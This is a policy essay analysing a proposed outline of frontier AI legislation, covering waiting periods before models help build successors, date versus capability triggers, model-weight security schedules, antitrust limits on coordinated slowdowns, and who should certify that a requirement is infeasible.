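Amodei published his plan on the same day that Altman and Brockman published theirs. He calls it "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation", and it has five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

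Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that, under the last principle, a government agency could block a company from training or deploying a model that reached a certain level of ability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level. Officials could also use the testing principle to stop a release, or even training and internal use, if a model posed an unacceptable risk. This goes further than Amodei's June proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would have let the government block or deter only deployment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that companies would still be liable for damage caused by their carelessness even if they followed the new rules.

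The power to block a model would make a capability threshold much harder to ignore. But the published accounts of Amodei's plan do not specify the capability levels or the safeguards required at each, which determine how strict the law would be. A government could adopt his outline and still set standards that every developer already meets.

#### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one. The responsible agency could extend the wait, which is meant to stop AI systems from building ever better successors faster than people can study them. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.

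Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. It may lengthen the period over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. During the wait, its staff can still use the new model for safety and security research if they have found it safe for internal use.

How much a wait slows development depends on how quickly a developer can build new models. If it finishes one every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves 106 days in which the newest model can help build the next, while a 90-day wait leaves 30. The developer can use its older models during the wait, so its research would slow but not stop.

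The wait would matter more if AI systems could build a successor almost immediately. With a 14-day wait, they could still produce up to 26 generations in a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would limit them to four to six. This supports Amodei's case for the longer period, but even four generations could bring a large change if each was much better than the last.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks even the longer waits would let development go "too fast". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as saying nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The waiting period limits one cause of faster progress, but companies could still speed up by hiring researchers, buying computers or making better use of existing models.

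Companies could also avoid the wait by splitting one large improvement into several small ones, none of which would produce a model that counted as much more capable. A regulator could prevent this by adding up all improvements since the last model that went through a wait. The exemption for safety research would be harder to police, because a tool for finding errors in training can make a model both safer and more capable.

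Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself, and that Amodei's essay gives no evidence that anyone checks the 14 days or publishes a record of how staff use the model. Tech Trenches also notes that the essay names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit. Embedded evaluators could do much of the checking if they had access to records of every research task that used the new model.

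Outsiders had one partial check on Anthropic's separate decision to postpone pretraining. According to Tech Trenches, the company's October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. But the prospectus gave outsiders no way to verify the dates.

### Dates and capability triggers

A phase-in can move to its next step on a fixed date or when a model reaches a set level of capability. Fixed dates are risky because nobody knows how capable models will be by then. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it rises eightfold in a year. A law that gave developers twelve months to secure models capable of a week's work would then take effect when models could do eight weeks' work.

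The table assumes that models can complete 40-hour tasks, about a week's work for one person, when a law passes.

| Time for task length to double | Task length after a 12-month phase-in | Time until models reach 320-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 113 hours | 24 months |
| 4 months | 320 hours | 12 months |
| 2 months | 2,560 hours | 6 months |

Nobody can be sure which row will apply. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Regular reviews do not solve the problem if they are too far apart. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework for legislation proposed reviewing at least once a year which developers the rules cover. With a four-month doubling time, models could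 change eightfold between yearly reviews.

A capability trigger starts the duty at roughly the same level of danger however fast AI advances. It also lets people who disagree about when AI will reach that level support the same rule, as the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments argues. But it leaves the developer unsure how long it has to prepare. A developer that needs two years to build a safeguard for 320-hour models would finish on time in the first row, a year late in the second and eighteen months late in the third.

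A wrong forecast therefore mostly hurts the public under a date trigger and the developer under a capability trigger. The developer is better able to handle a wrong forecast because it knows more about its next model and can slow down. However, it also has more influence over whether testers find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, whereas a date is much harder to dispute.

Regulators can also use a date to delay models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed. A government could, for example, forbid any model above a certain level before 2029, which would give everyone a known period to prepare. The government would also need to require the safeguards, or a developer could wait until 2029 and proceed without them.

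### A schedule for protecting model weights

Security for model weights needs both date and capability triggers. Companies have to order hardware and build facilities long before they need them, so dates suit that preparation, while a capability trigger suits the decision to train or use a dangerous model.

The schedule below uses the top two of RAND's security levels, SL4 and SL5, which are meant to stop attacks by leading states. It assumes that the law passes in January 2027, and that at that point models can complete 40-hour tasks and developers have SL3.

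| Step | Deadline | Requirement | If the developer misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | July 2027 | Approved designs, hardware orders and sites for isolated facilities | It cannot train a more capable model |
| Interim level | January 2028, or before a model reaches 80-hour tasks if that comes first | SL4 | It cannot train a more capable model, and must take any model past 80 hours offline |
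| Higher level | January 2029, or before a model reaches 320-hour tasks if that comes first | SL5 | It cannot train a more capable model, and must take any model past 320 hours offline |

The task lengths are only examples, and a regulator would choose them by estimating how much harm a stolen model could do. The date for SL5 falls within the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029.

Suppose a developer needs one year to reach SL4 and two years to reach SL5, and works on both from the start. Its models' task length doubles every four months whenever it is free to improve them. The models reach 80-hour tasks in May 2027, and the developer then has to wait until January 2028 for SL4. The models could reach 320-hour tasks in September 2028, but the developer must wait until January 2029 for SL5. Without the waits, they would have reached 320-hour tasks in January 2028, so the schedule delays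 the developer by a year in total.

If the law contained only the dates, the same developer would never have to wait. Its models would reach 320-hour tasks, which require SL5, just as it finished SL4. By the time it finished SL5, they would have reached 2,560-hour tasks, more than a year's work for one person. The developer would meet every deadline, but for most of those two years its best model would have weaker protection than its abilities required.

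The penalty has to be one the government would actually impose. Here a late developer could keep selling its existing models as long as they stayed below the relevant capability level. It would keep most of its income, and its customers would not suddenly lose a service. Governments should find this easier to enforce than a threat to close the company, especially if several developers were late together. Falling behind would still be costly, so developers would have a strong reason to start early.

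Developers might try to keep a model's test results just below 80 or 320 hours. Tests can also miss some of what a model can do, so the regulator should leave a margin. If testers might underestimate task length by half, a result of 160 hours should trigger the duty meant for 320-hour models. If task length doubles every four months, this would bring the deadline forward by four months.

The regulator also needs to check the security level, since a company could buy all the required equipment and use it badly. Government specialists could regularly attack each developer's systems to test them, as Nevo has proposed. A failed test would give the regulator a clear reason to stop the developer from advancing, though a pass would not prove that no state could break in.

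### Antitrust limits on shared thresholds

Developers that agree to slow down together could break competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious when rivals agree to produce less. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed not to train past a certain perplexity, a customer could argue that they had conspired to withhold better products.

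A safety motive might not protect developers from antitrust liability. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would encourage engineers to do inferior work and endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because it rested on the idea that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who argued that competition makes AI unsafe would face a similar difficulty, though a narrow technical standard might be easier to defend than a ban on bidding.

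Courts have good reason to be suspicious of safety talks between AI developers, who could use them to agree on how little to spend on safety, much as American car makers allegedly conspired to delay emission controls.

Some forms of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Companies can publish test methods, warn one another about attacks and lobby together for a law. A company can also publish its own perplexity scores, as OpenAI did, without making an agreement with anyone. Private exchanges of training schedules would be riskier, because rivals could use them to coordinate product release dates.

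A government can avoid most of this antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, since developers would then be following a law rather than an agreement with their competitors. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already offers an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government approves for national defence, but officials would have to decide that limits on AI development qualify. They would also need to supervise the agreements closely and keep developers from discussing prices or customers.

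Altman suggested that companies discuss perplexity under the White House accord, according to Mint. A voluntary accord doesn't change antitrust law, so companies would still need legal protection before agreeing to stop at a particular score. US protection wouldn't apply in the European Union, which has its own rules against agreements that restrict competition.

### Who should certify that a requirement is infeasible

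Before a regulator grants an exemption or postpones a deadline, someone has to establish that the developer cannot comply. The developer should supply the evidence, because it knows the most about its own systems, but neither it nor its rivals should judge the claim. Rivals may want to burden a competitor or to win a looser rule for everyone.

In June Amodei suggested that a government agency, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, could evaluate models. Either could also assess developers' claims that they cannot meet a threshold. Private organisations may find it easier to hire specialists, but if developers chose and paid them, these organisations would have a reason to accept weak excuses. The government could instead assign an assessor to each case and pay the assessor from a levy on the industry.

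The right expert and the right response depend on why the developer says it cannot comply.

| The developer's claim | Who should assess it | Useful evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how to build the safeguard | Technical experts with no stake in the company | Serious attempts that failed, and no working example elsewhere | Fund research and keep the dangerous model out of use |
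| There was not enough time | Engineers who audit large projects | When the company ordered equipment and hired staff | A short exemption if it started promptly and can restrict the model |
| Rivals would overtake it | The regulator, with access to those rivals | The rivals' actual plans and safeguards | A common rule |
| Nobody can prove that the safeguard works | Independent evaluators and security specialists | Results of attacks, and the limits of those tests | Prescribed protections with a larger safety margin |

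Assessors may need to see information that would help an attacker or a competitor. METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the findings were made public, according to Tech Trenches. An assessor could publish its conclusion, any disagreement among its members and a statement of how much the secret evidence affected the result. Those who granted the exemption should see all the evidence.

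A certificate of infeasibility should not itself give the developer permission to continue. Experts can judge whether anyone knows how to protect a model from a state attacker, but they cannot infer from that how much risk the public should bear if nobody does. A regulator or legislature should decide that separately, as the D.C. Circuit required EPA to do for vinyl chloride. If officials let the developer proceed, they should publish their estimate of the risk, their reasons for accepting it and the date the permission ends.
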